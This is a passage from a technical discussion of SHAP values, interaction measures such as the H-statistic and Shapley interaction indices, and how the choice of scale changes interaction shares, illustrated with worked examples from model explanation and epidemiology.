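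Hiabu and colleagues also show cancellation with correlated variables. For the model X1 + X2 + 2·X1·X2, with a correlation of 0.3, X1 gets 0 at the point (1, −0.7) because its half of the interaction, −0.4, cancels its main effect of 0.4. They conclude that explanations of single predictions can't be meaningful for correlated variables unless they list the interactions separately. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, since the 0 is a correct average of what X1 adds. But a reader who sees only the 0 can't distinguish X1 from a variable that the model doesn't use.

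### From SHAP values to percentages

To get one figure per variable, analysts usually take the absolute value of each SHAP value, average over many cases, and rescale the averages to sum to 100%:

share of Xi = average |SHAP value of Xi| / Σ average |SHAP value of Xj|, where the sum runs over all variables.

Suppose that X1 is +1 or −1 and X2 is +2 or −2, independently and with equal probability. The model f = X1 + X2 + X1·X2 then has four equally common cases:

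| X1 | X2 | Prediction | SHAP value of X1 | SHAP value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Each variable's SHAP values average to 0, so analysts average their absolute values instead. These averages are 1 for X1 and 2 for X2, so X1 gets 33% of the total and X2 gets 67%.

The percentages are shares of a total of 3, which has no obvious meaning. It equals neither the variance of the predictions, which is 9, nor their average distance from the mean, which is 2.5.

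Other ways of averaging give other percentages. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) uses the variance of each variable's SHAP values, which gives 29% for X1 and 71% for X2. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute values of the main effect and the interaction shares before adding them, so that they can't cancel. X1 then gets 1 + 1 = 2 and X2 gets 2 + 1 = 3, or 40% and 60%.

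### Neither variance nor accuracy

The Shapley effects in this example, which do divide the output variance, are also 33% and 67%, but only by coincidence. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent variables. X1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, while X2 is 10 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Their variances are 1 and 0.99, so each accounts for about half of the output variance. Their average absolute SHAP values are 1 and 0.198, or 83% and 17%. The shares differ because variance uses squared deviations, which give much more weight than absolute values to rare, large contributions, such as those of an uncommon disease in a model of medical costs.

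The gap between SHAP and accuracy is more serious, because SHAP values don't involve the outcome. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent and have the same distribution, with variance 1, and that Y is X1 plus noise. X2 is unrelated to Y but happened to correlate with it in a small training sample, so the fitted model is X1 + 0.5·X2. X2 gets 33% of the total average absolute SHAP value. On new data, X2 only adds error and reduces the model's accuracy from 1 to 0.75, so Hentschel's decomposition of accuracy would give it −0.25.

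*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (González, 2026) compared models that predict which of 199 mutated protein fragments from tumours provoke an immune response. In every model with a separate weight for each gene, the fragment's source gene received between 68.7% and 81.7% of the SHAP total, but in tree-based models it received at most 3.7%. González then refitted the models without certain variables and found that the gene was dispensable. The HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that presents the fragment to immune cells, was the variable that all twelve kinds of model needed.

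González then shuffled the gene labels among the fragments and repeated the analysis, and the shuffled labels got the same share as the real ones. The data contain 173 genes, so at least 147 of them occur only once, and a model can use such a gene's weight to memorize a single outcome. González recommends this shuffling test for any variable with many categories in a small dataset. The test takes little effort, and without it, readers should be wary of a large SHAP percentage for such a variable.

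There is also evidence that SHAP totals track accuracy fairly well in some applications. *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained models on several thousand subsets of the variables in each dataset. The summed SHAP importance of a subset predicted the retrained model's loss surprisingly well, although in a few cases more important subsets had higher losses. SHAP percentages can therefore help find promising variables, but refitting is still necessary to confirm that they matter for accuracy.

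The paper that introduced SAGE, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), describes average absolute SHAP as a heuristic. It also mentions applying SHAP to each case's loss instead of its prediction, which brings the outcome into the calculation. Another solution is to report two measures. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses permutation importance for performance on new data and SHAP for the size and direction of each variable's effect on the predictions.

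### When an average of zero is misleading

A variable with a tiny SHAP percentage may not be safe to drop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with a two-variable model whose data all lie on a ring. The SHAP value of X1 is 0 at every point of the ring, yet the output there clearly depends on X1. This is possible because marginal removal also evaluates the model at points off the ring, where they chose the outputs to cancel X1's contributions.

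They also offer a simple repair, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately and compute the SHAP values for the shuffled cases. If a variable's average absolute SHAP value is then 0, the model doesn't depend on it for any combination of values that shuffling can produce, including all those in the original data. A small average guarantees that removing the variable changes the predictions little on average over the shuffled cases. The guarantee holds even for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, however inaccurate its values are.

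The repair works only for small averages. A large average may come entirely from shuffled cases that never occur in reality, so it doesn't show that the variable matters for real cases.

### The objections of Kumar and colleagues

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the Shapley value is the wrong tool for explaining models in general. In their view, one must choose between marginal removal, which creates unrealistic cases, and conditional removal, which requires extra modelling.

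With conditional removal, the shares also depend on which variables the analyst lists. Suppose the model is A·B, where A and B are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. When both are +1, each gets half of the prediction. If C, an exact copy of B, is added to the list, A's share rises to 2/3 and B and C get 1/6 each. Together, B and C now get 1/3, compared with 1/2 for B alone, although the predictions are the same. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason.

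Another objection is to the additivity axiom. If a model multiplies independent variables with mean 0, every variable gets an equal share of every prediction, whatever the variables' values. For X1·X2 at the point (1, 10), each gets 5, even though raising X1 by one unit would add 10 to the output and raising X2 by one unit would add only 1.

SHAP values can mislead people about which way to change a variable. For the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average prediction is 0. Someone with x = 1 has a prediction of 2 and a SHAP value of +2. This person might therefore try to raise x, but 2 is the model's maximum, so any change in x would lower the prediction.

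These examples prove that a SHAP value is not the effect of changing a variable, but it may still be a reasonable way to divide the distance between a prediction and the average prediction. In the product model, neither variable has an effect alone, so an equal split is defensible. Herren and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues made a similar reply in 2020, saying that nothing is wrong with the general approach but users have to work out which version of the Shapley value suits their problem.

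That puts a lot of responsibility on users. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP results but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

A more recent proposal, *GRANITE*, divides the data into regions in which the methods agree. For a model that contains 3·X1·X2, where X2 is +1 or −1, it would separate the cases by X2. The term is then 3·X1 in one region and −3·X1 in the other, so there is no interaction left to divide between X1 and X2. Separating the data by a suitable variable can also reduce the disagreement between marginal and conditional SHAP. The drawback is that each region has its own set of percentages.

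### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about what one can learn from such values. The result covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single variables, each variable gets the contribution it would get from its own function.

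The theorem concerns how a model responds to a small change in one variable around a given case. For any such response and any SHAP value, some model has both, provided the class of models is flexible enough and some of the comparison data lie outside the range of the change.

When a model has only one variable, that variable's SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. We can change the average as much as we like by altering the model far from the case, while leaving it unchanged nearby. A SHAP value of +1 is therefore compatible with a model that rises, falls or stays flat around the case. A test that uses only the SHAP value to tell two such responses apart can't guarantee better results than random guessing.

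The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the class, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used SHAP to judge whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable. In almost all experiments, SHAP's accuracy was close to that of random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near a case, such as its slope there, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

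The problem doesn't arise for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users of other models ask a precise question and run the model many times on changed inputs. In one example with ten variables, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity over 90% of the time without false alarms. Their advice is good for anyone who wants to know the effect of a change. The theorem is less relevant to average absolute SHAP as a summary of many cases, because it is about inferences from a single case.

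Two papers from 2023 use a different standard, under which a variable is relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that an irrelevant variable can have a nonzero Shapley value and that a relevant one can have a Shapley value of 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that irrelevant variables can rank above relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

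Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or no debt, and all four combinations are equally common. For an applicant with a high income and some debt, the income guarantees approval, so debt is irrelevant. The approval rate is 75% overall, 100% for applicants with a high income and 50% for those with debt. This applicant's SHAP values are therefore +37.5 percentage points for income and −12.5 for debt. The −12.5 is wrong as an explanation of what guaranteed the approval, but reasonable as a comparison with the average applicant, for whom debt is a disadvantage.

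The newest theorem concerns rankings. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when variables are strongly interchangeable, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete in the sense of ranking every pair. The proof is short. If some equally good models rely more on X1 and others more on X2, a faithful ranking has to change with the model, and a stable one has to be wrong for some of them. The result applies to any measure of importance, not just SHAP. (Caraker and colleagues describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP combines them.)

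Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose training at least 25 models with different random seeds and averaging the SHAP importances, which reduced the rate of reversals to below 1%. Interchangeable variables are then ranked as ties. However, the averaged percentages describe the whole collection of models, so a bank that has to explain a decision by the model it uses still needs that model's own SHAP values.

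## Measuring interactions and separating them from correlation

A single percentage per variable combines what the variable contributes alone with what it contributes jointly with others. To separate the two, an analyst has to measure the interactions. This is fairly easy when the variables are independent, but when they are correlated, a measure can show an interaction that isn't in the data or miss one that is.

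### The H-statistic

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced the H-statistic, which is based on partial dependence, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). A model's partial dependence on X1 at the value 2 is its average prediction when X1 is set to 2 in every case and the other variables are left as they are. Repeating this for other values of X1 gives a curve, F1. Doing the same for pairs of X1 and X2 values gives a surface, F12.

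Shift each of these so that it averages 0 over the data. If the model contains no interaction between X1 and X2, the surface is then the sum of the two curves. The H-statistic measures how far it departs from that sum:

H² = Σ (F12 − F1 − F2)² / Σ F12²,

where both sums run over the cases in the data. For X1 + X2 + X1·X2, with independent variables of mean 0 and variance 1, the curves are x1 and x2. What remains is x1·x2, which has a variance of 1 out of 3, so H² is 33%. (Friedman and Popescu's charts show H itself, which is 58% here, so it is worth checking which of the two a program returns.)

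A second version compares one variable with all the others together. It subtracts the partial dependence on X1 and the partial dependence on all the other variables from the model's output, then divides the variance of the remainder by the variance of the output. With independent variables, the result is X1's total Sobol index minus its first-order index. For x1 in Fumagalli and colleagues' function, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, this difference is 60 − 20 = 40%.

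Friedman and Popescu use the versions in sequence:

1. Compute the one-variable version for each important variable, to find those that take part in any interaction.
2. For each of those, compute H² for its pairs.
3. If a variable interacts with two others, compute a three-variable version, which also subtracts the pairwise parts. This shows whether there is a three-way interaction or only separate pairs.
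4. Compare every result with what the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find.

The last step is necessary because a fitted model always contains some accidental interactions. Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the cases, and add the shuffled errors to its predictions. This creates an artificial outcome that has no interactions, while the original variables and their correlations stay the same. They then fit the full model to this outcome, recompute H, and repeat the process. In their test with 5,000 cases and 100 variables, ten repetitions were enough to identify a three-way interaction and a separate two-way interaction, and the variables that acted additively showed no sign of interactions.

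### When the denominator is small

The pairwise H² measures an interaction as a share of the pair's own joint effect, so a pair with almost no effect on the prediction can still score 100%. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give an example with four independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The true function is 10·X1 + X1·X2, and the fitted model also contains a spurious term, say 0.01·X3·X4. For X1 and X2, the interaction has a variance of 1 and the main effect a variance of 100, so H² is 1/101, or about 1%. X3 and X4 have no main effects, so their H² is 100% for any nonzero coefficient on the spurious term, however small.

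The H-statistic can rank spurious interactions above real ones. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a test with boosted trees and a standard artificial dataset in which x1 and x2 interact. The H-statistic failed to detect that interaction and was highest for two other pairs, x8 with x9 and x7 with x10, although none of these four variables affected the outcome.

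Friedman and Popescu anticipated this problem. They wrote that the pairwise statistic tests whether an interaction is present, not how much it matters, and that analysts interested in its importance should divide by the variance of the whole model's output. In the coin-flip example, this gives the true pair about 1% and the spurious pair 0.0001%. This version is the right one for percentage contributions. With independent variables, it is the share of output variance from the pair's own functional ANOVA term, whereas the superset index also includes higher-order terms that contain the pair.

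Even then, deciding whether an H² value is large takes judgement. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that H² ranges from 0 to 1, but that nobody has established which values are high.

### When the inputs are unrealistic

Changing the denominator doesn't help with correlated variables, because partial dependence is a form of marginal removal and so evaluates the model at combinations of values that may never occur. Suppose that X2 is a copy of X1, with mean 0 and variance 1. The models X1² and X1·X2 then make the same prediction in every case that can occur, but H² is 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

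Friedman and Popescu explain that a model can imitate a curved effect of one variable through interactions with variables that are highly correlated with it, so even a very accurate model can contain interactions that do not exist in reality. Whether a learning algorithm produces the curved effect or the interactions is partly luck. For tree models, Friedman and Popescu suggest giving a bonus to splits on variables already used in the same branch, and making this bonus as large as possible without worsening the predictions. This discourages a tree from combining two nearly identical variables in one rule, but it does not help with other kinds of model.

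Weaker correlations also distort the result. When X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5, H² for X1 + X2 + X1·X2 is 1.25/4.25, or 29%, whereas the generalized functional ANOVA gave the interaction 11%.

### Three ways to assign higher-order terms

The Shapley value also has versions for interactions. They start from the surplus that two variables produce together, given a set T of other variables that are already available:

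v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

Analysts usually report interactions only for sets of variables up to a certain size, most often pairs. Ten variables have 45 pairs but also 968 larger sets, which may have interactions of their own. The main indices differ in how they account for these larger interactions when they are not reported separately.

The Shapley interaction index (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) treats the pair as a single player and averages the surplus over all orders of entry. The three-way interaction shows up in the surplus only if the third variable has already entered, which happens in half of the orders, so each of the three pairs gets 1/2. For single variables, the index is the ordinary Shapley value, which already includes a share of every interaction. As *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes, the index doesn't satisfy the efficiency condition, so the figures for variables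 and pairs don't add up to the prediction.

Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal restored efficiency in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019). They let the two variables enter separately and calculate their surplus given only the variables that come before both. For a three-way interaction of size 1, the third variable comes before both in a third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3. A further condition, "interaction distribution", keeps higher-order terms out of all sets smaller than the maximum size. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares this to a Taylor series, because single variables get only their own terms, like the lower orders of the series, and the pairs receive the remainder.

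Faith-Shap finds the formula with only single-variable and pairwise terms that best fits all the values v(S) while exactly matching those for the empty and full sets. For the three-way interaction, this formula gives each pair 1/2 and each single variable −1/6. It therefore returns −1/6 with one variable available, 1/6 with two and 1 with three, whereas the correct values are 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley–Taylor figures return 0, 1/3 and 1, so their total squared error is twice as large.

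The table shows the three indices for Fumagalli and colleagues' function when all three variables equal 1. Each of the function's five terms is then 1, so the prediction is 5.

| Index | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x2 | x1 and x3 | x2 and x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.00 |
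| Faith-Shap | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

All three give an interaction between x1 and x3, although the function has no term in just those two. This interaction appears because the function has a three-way term and the analysis stops at pairs. If the analyst allows sets of three, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both return the five terms exactly. With pairs only, Shapley–Taylor is easier to read because it leaves the main effects unchanged. Faith-Shap is better for approximating what the model predicts when some variables are missing, but a reader may mistake its 0.83 for the main effect, which is 1.

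(The SHAP interaction values in common software for tree models take the first row and subtract half of each pair's figure from both of its variables. In this example, that gives the same numbers as Faith-Shap.)

An interaction value also doesn't show how the variables interact. At the bank that approves applicants with a high income or no debt, where all four combinations are equally common, the interaction value for an applicant with both advantages is 100 − 100 − 100 + 75 = −25 percentage points. If another bank requires both, the value for an applicant with a high income but some debt is 0 − 50 − 0 + 25, again −25. The interactions differ because the first applicant would be approved even without the high income, while the second is rejected despite it.

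*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes labels such as "redundant" and "gated" for the two cases. Assigning a label requires the effect of the other variables alone, which is +25 points at the first bank and −25 at the second. In tests with known answers, interaction values alone never distinguished the two cases, while the labels were correct about three quarters of the time. Oh's method was slightly worse than dedicated indices at finding which pairs interact in fitted models, with a precision of 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.91 to 0.95. But the labels worked about as well when Oh computed them from Shapley interaction values, so the two can be used together.

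### Pure interaction

The same surplus formula works for explained variance, but its sign has a different meaning there because the surplus is the net effect of interaction and dependence between the variables. For the product of two coin flips, the surplus is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100%. In the copy example, it is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100%, although the model contains no interaction, because the variables are dependent.

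König and colleagues separate the two. Their method works for any two groups of variables, for example one variable and all the rest:

1. Find the explained variance of each group alone and of both together. The difference between the joint value and the sum of the separate values is what they call the cooperative impact.
2. Fit the best model of the form g1 + g2, where g1 uses only the first group and g2 only the second. Each part may be as curved as necessary, and may contain interactions within its own group.
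3. Subtract this additive model from the best unrestricted model. The remainder, h, is the pure interaction, and its variance is the interaction part.
4. Attribute the rest of the cooperative impact to dependence.

They illustrate the method with exam points. Half of the students did their homework (X1 = 1), half studied for ten hours (X2 = 1), and 75% did both or neither. Students who did at least one get 8 points, and the others get none. The variance of the points is 15, and each variable alone explains 9 of it. The best additive model is 1 + 4·X1 + 4·X2. It is 3 points too low for students who did exactly one of the two and 1 point too high for everyone else, so the pure interaction has a variance of 3. As percentages, each variable alone explains 60%, the interaction adds 20%, and dependence between the variables subtracts 40%.

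Step 4 works because the pure interaction averages 0 for every value of either group. If it didn't, g1 or g2 could absorb the difference and the additive model would not be the best one. So h adds nothing to what either group explains alone, and it is uncorrelated with g1 and g2. The cooperative impact is then

v(both) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − [ Var(E[g1 | X2]) + Var(E[g2 | X1]) + 2·Cov(g1, g2) ].

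The first two terms in the brackets are the cross-predictability, which is how much of each group's effect can be predicted from the other group. The covariance term appears because the joint value contains 2·Cov(g1, g2) once, while the two separate values each contain it.

Cross-predictability can only reduce the cooperative impact, but the covariance can have either sign, so a positive cooperative impact does not prove that there is an interaction. In another example, homework is worth 4 points and a review session 2, and students who did their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone explains 0% of the variance, homework alone explains 75%, and both together explain 100%. There is no interaction, but the remaining 25% appears only when both variables are known, because students who attend the session gain 2 points from it but are less likely to have done their homework.

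### How the two parts can cancel

The formula also shows why two versions of König and colleagues' function Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are normal with variance 1, have the same explained variances. One version has c = 0 and no correlation, and the other has c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5.

The variance of Y is 2 + 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 1.25 = 10.5. The best additive model consists of two curves, each of the form x + 0.98·x² apart from a constant. As in the generalized functional ANOVA, the squares take over the predictable part of the product. The calculation then has three parts:

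- The product term √6·X1·X2 has a variance of 7.5. The squares reproduce 4.8 of this, so the pure interaction has a variance of 2.7.
- Each curve has a variance of 2.92, of which the other variable can predict 0.37. The cross-predictability is 0.74.
- The covariance of the curves is 0.98, and twice that is 1.96.

Dependence therefore subtracts 0.74 + 1.96 = 2.70, exactly as much as the interaction adds. One can check the values for single variables the same way. For example, X1 alone explains 2.92 + 0.37 + 1.96 = 5.25, half of 10.5.

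| | c = 0, no correlation | c = √6, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 50% | 50% |
| X2 alone | 50% | 50% |
| Pure interaction | 0% | +25.7% |
| Cross-predictability | 0% | −7.0% |
| Covariance | 0% | −18.7% |
| Both together | 100% | 100% |

For the second version, the H-statistic would be 7.5/10.5, or 71%, because it counts the whole product term as interaction. Both 71% and 26% correctly describe a part of the same function. The 26% is the share of explained variance an analyst would lose by ruling out interactions.

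No method that uses only v(S) can distinguish the two versions, because both have the same values of v(S) and therefore produce the same result. This applies to LOCO, Shapley effects and PME, and to the Shapley interaction indices when they are applied to explained variance.

The versions differ in the explained variance of the best additive model, which is 100% in the first and 74% in the second. This number isn't on the list, because v(S) restricts which variables a model may use, whereas additivity restricts how the model may combine them. Knowing the correlation as well as the listed values is still not enough to determine the share of pure interaction. König and colleagues give three functions of two variables with a correlation of 0.5, each with explained variances of about 70%, 30% and 100%. By their formula, the share of pure interaction in the three functions is 0%, 10% and 27%,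 respectively.

### Houses and wine

To apply the decomposition to one variable's LOCO score, an analyst needs three models besides the full model: one with only that variable, one with all the other variables, and the additive model. The interaction part is the full model's accuracy on new data minus the additive model's. König and colleagues did this for median house prices in 20,433 Californian districts.

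Longitude and latitude had the highest LOCO scores, mostly because of interactions. Income and closeness to the ocean were useful predictors alone, but they had low scores because other variables could replace them. A reader of a LOCO ranking would have thought that location matters for house prices and income hardly does.

Their second dataset contains quality ratings for 6,496 wines. Citric acid was one of the best single predictors but had a LOCO score near zero, mostly because it shares its information with volatile acidity. Residual sugar had one of the highest scores but predicted almost nothing alone, with a correlation with quality of −0.03. Sugar makes wine denser, and denser wines had lower ratings. Among wines of similar density, the correlation between sugar and quality averaged 0.17. As with the review session, the high score was due to dependence, not an interaction.

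The interaction part of a variable's contribution depends on which other variables are analysed with it. When König and colleagues analysed sugar with one other variable at a time, interactions played a larger role than when they compared it with all the others at once. They explain that a model with only two variables has to use an interaction to capture what further variables could otherwise capture.

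The method also relies on good models. If the additive model misses a curve that the full model captures, the difference will look like an interaction. Whether an interaction exists can depend on the outcome scale. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with only main effects on the log-hazard scale has interactions on the scale of survival probabilities.

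### Testing the measures on known interactions

Gao and Sun compared interaction measures on twelve artificial functions, with 10,000 cases each and 32 repetitions. The table gives the average share of the truly interacting pairs that each measure ranked among its top 15.

| Measure | True pairs in the top 15 |
|---|---|
| Numerator of H² alone | 88% |
| SHAP interaction values for trees | 87% |
| Faith-Shap | 56% |
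| H² | 48% |

H², its numerator and the SHAP interaction values were computed from the same fitted models. The Faith-Shap result comes from a separate reference implementation, so its lower score is weaker evidence against Faith-Shap. The comparison between H² and its numerator is the most informative because they differ only in the division. In 88% of the false pairs in the top 15 by H², neither variable affected the outcome.

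Even a good ranking of interactions doesn't show how many of them are real. Friedman and Popescu's comparison with artificial outcomes was meant to determine this, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many pairs. Fifty variables have 1,225 pairs, and Gao and Sun calculate that selecting three of them under a strict correction for multiple testing would take about 63,000 model refits. When they instead used 100 refits and a normal approximation, they selected an average of 74 pairs in a design with three real interactions.

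Their own method, LENS, fits two models of the same kind to separate halves of the training data. It keeps a pair of variables if the second model reproduces the interaction pattern of the first and the reproduced part is large enough to matter. In the design with three real interactions, LENS returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs. On ten benchmark functions, it found 91% of the interactions above a minimum size and no false ones. A rival method found 45%.

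They also tried it on 678,013 French motor insurance policies. In one split of the data, the strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern. The interaction comes from new cars of one brand, which had 0.45 claims per year in the raw data, compared with 0.08 for older cars of that brand and at most 0.19 for new cars of other brands. The interaction between the car's age and the region ranked fifth of 36, so an analyst who kept the five strongest pairs would have included it, but the second model reproduced only 3% of its pattern.

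Replication removes noise but not errors that the learning algorithm makes every time. Gao and Sun show this with an outcome that contains the product of two variables, each of which has a near-copy with a correlation of 0.9. In 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two false pairs involving the copies. Both fitted models did contain the false interactions, at about a seventh of the strength of the true one. In 56 of 60 runs with neural networks, LENS returned only the true pair.

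## How the choice of scale changes the shares

All the interaction measures above take the outcome's scale as given, but the choice of scale alone can create an interaction, as in the survival models. To state a share, an analyst has to choose whether to divide a risk, its logarithm or a variance, and this choice can reverse the sign of an interaction.

### Asbestos and smoking on two scales

*On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence in epidemiology* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) contains a teaching example about asbestos, smoking and lung cancer. Out of 1,000 people with neither exposure, 1 develops lung cancer within ten years. Asbestos alone adds 4 cases and smoking alone adds 9, so the risks are 5 and 10 per 1,000. With both exposures, the risk is 35 per 1,000.

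The two exposures together therefore add 34 cases. Asbestos alone explains 4 of these and smoking alone explains 9. The other 21, or 62%, are the interaction. Write p11 for the risk with both exposures, p10 with asbestos only, p01 with smoking only and p00 with neither. The joint effect then splits into two separate effects and an interaction:

p11 − p00 = (p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00) + (p11 − p10 − p01 + p00).

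We can also compare the risks as ratios. Asbestos multiplies the background risk by 5 and smoking multiplies it by 10. If the effects simply multiplied, the joint risk would be 50 per 1,000, but it is only 35, or 0.7 times as much. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the same split gives

ln 35 = ln 5 + ln 10 + ln 0.7, or 3.555 = 1.609 + 2.303 − 0.357.

The interaction is now −10% of the joint effect. Real data show the same reversal. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) cites lung cancer risks from 1986 of 1.1 per 1,000 with neither asbestos exposure nor smoking, 6.7 with asbestos alone, 9.5 with smoking alone and 45.0 with both.

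| | Teaching example, risk | Teaching example, log risk | 1986 data, risk | 1986 data, log risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos alone | 12% | 45% | 13% | 49% |
| Smoking alone | 26% | 65% | 19% | 58% |
| Interaction | 62% | −10% | 68% | −7% |
| Shapley share of asbestos | 43% | 40% | 47% | 45% |
| Shapley share of smoking | 57% | 60% | 53% | 55% |

The Shapley shares barely change between the scales, because each exposure gets half of the interaction whatever its sign. The last two rows alone therefore don't show that the interaction changed sign. Shapley shares can differ more between scales in other cases. If one exposure doubles a risk, another multiplies it by 50, and both together multiply it by 100, the weaker exposure gets 15% on the log scale and 26% on the risk scale.

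Logistic regression, the usual model for yes/no outcomes, works with the logarithm of the odds. Odds and risks are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. The interaction in the teaching example is −9% on the log-odds scale. Many machine-learning classifiers also add up their terms as log odds, and SHAP software may break down that score instead of the probability, so analysts can end up with shares on this scale without choosing it.

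VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both exposures affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Saying that two causes "interact" without naming the scale therefore adds little to saying that both are causes. Some scales also leave almost no interaction. In the teaching example, if we take the eighth root of each risk, the interaction falls to about half a percent of the joint effect. Nobody has a reason to use eighth roots, but we can't rule them out from the data.

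Some interactions remain when the scale changes. In a breast cancer trial that VanderWeele and Knol describe, patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. An effect that is harmful in one group and helpful in another has opposite signs on both scales. An interaction also remains when the effect is absent in one group, as with certain gene variants that seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers.

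### What the interaction is a percentage of

The 62% is a share of the 34 extra cases. Some epidemiologists divide by all 35 cases instead, which gives 60%. The two shares are close here because the background is small. They differ more in a breast cancer study that VanderWeele and Knol cite, where the odds ratio was 1.12 for alcohol alone, 1.21 for a gene variant alone and 2.09 for both. Breast cancer is rare enough to treat these as risk ratios. The interaction is 2.09 − 1.12 − 1.21 + 1 = 0.76, which is 70% of the joint effect but only 36% of the risk in people with both exposures. The 70% is the better measure of how much of the joint effect is interaction, because it would be 100% if neither exposure had an effect alone.

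We can also calculate how much of one exposure's effect depends on the other exposure. Suppose that 30% of people smoke, and that smoking is unrelated to asbestos exposure. Asbestos adds 4 cases per 1,000 among nonsmokers and 25 among smokers, for an average of 10.3. If nobody smoked, it would add only 4, so 61% of its effect is due to the interaction. If 5% of people are exposed to asbestos, the same calculation for smoking gives 10%. The interaction is the same, but smoking is more common than asbestos exposure. This calculation is useful when people can't change the exposure of main interest, such as a gene, but can change something it interacts with.

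### Why attributable fractions can exceed 100%

An attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Take 1,000 people with both exposures, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. Without asbestos there would be 10 cases, so removing it prevents 25 of 35, or 71%. Without smoking there would be 5 cases, so removing it prevents 30 of 35, or 86%. The two fractions sum to 157%. (Pearce and Greenland print 61% for 25/35 and hence a sum of 147%, which is a slip.)

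The 71% and 86% are both correct, but they describe overlapping groups of cases. In the simplest reading of the example, 21 of the 35 cases (60%) need both exposures, so removing either one prevents them, and they count towards both fractions. Removing both exposures prevents 34 cases, or 97%, which is 71 + 86 − 60.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives a similar example for head and neck cancer. The rates per 100,000 person-years are 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 75% of cases and alcohol for 67%. There is no interaction on the multiplicative scale, because 3 × 4 = 12, yet the fractions sum to 142%. Attributable fractions can therefore sum to more than 100% even when a logistic regression has no product term.

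The sum of the causes' shares has no upper limit as more causes are added. Phenylketonuria leads to intellectual disability only in people who both have a faulty gene and eat phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein. The gene accounts for 100% of the cases and so does the diet, which makes the sum 200%.

The count of 21 cases assumes that there is no confounding, that neither exposure ever prevents the disease, and that there is nobody for whom either exposure alone would be enough to cause it. Pearce and Greenland show why the last assumption matters with a group of two people, one who gets the disease from either exposure and one who gets it only from both together. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill, and both together make everyone ill, so the effects look exactly additive even though one person needs both exposures. VanderWeele and Knol give a safer interpretation by treating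 the interaction as a minimum. If neither exposure is ever preventive, at least 21 people per 1,000 would get lung cancer with both exposures but not with only one. Without that assumption, the minimum is p11 − p10 − p01, or 20 per 1,000.

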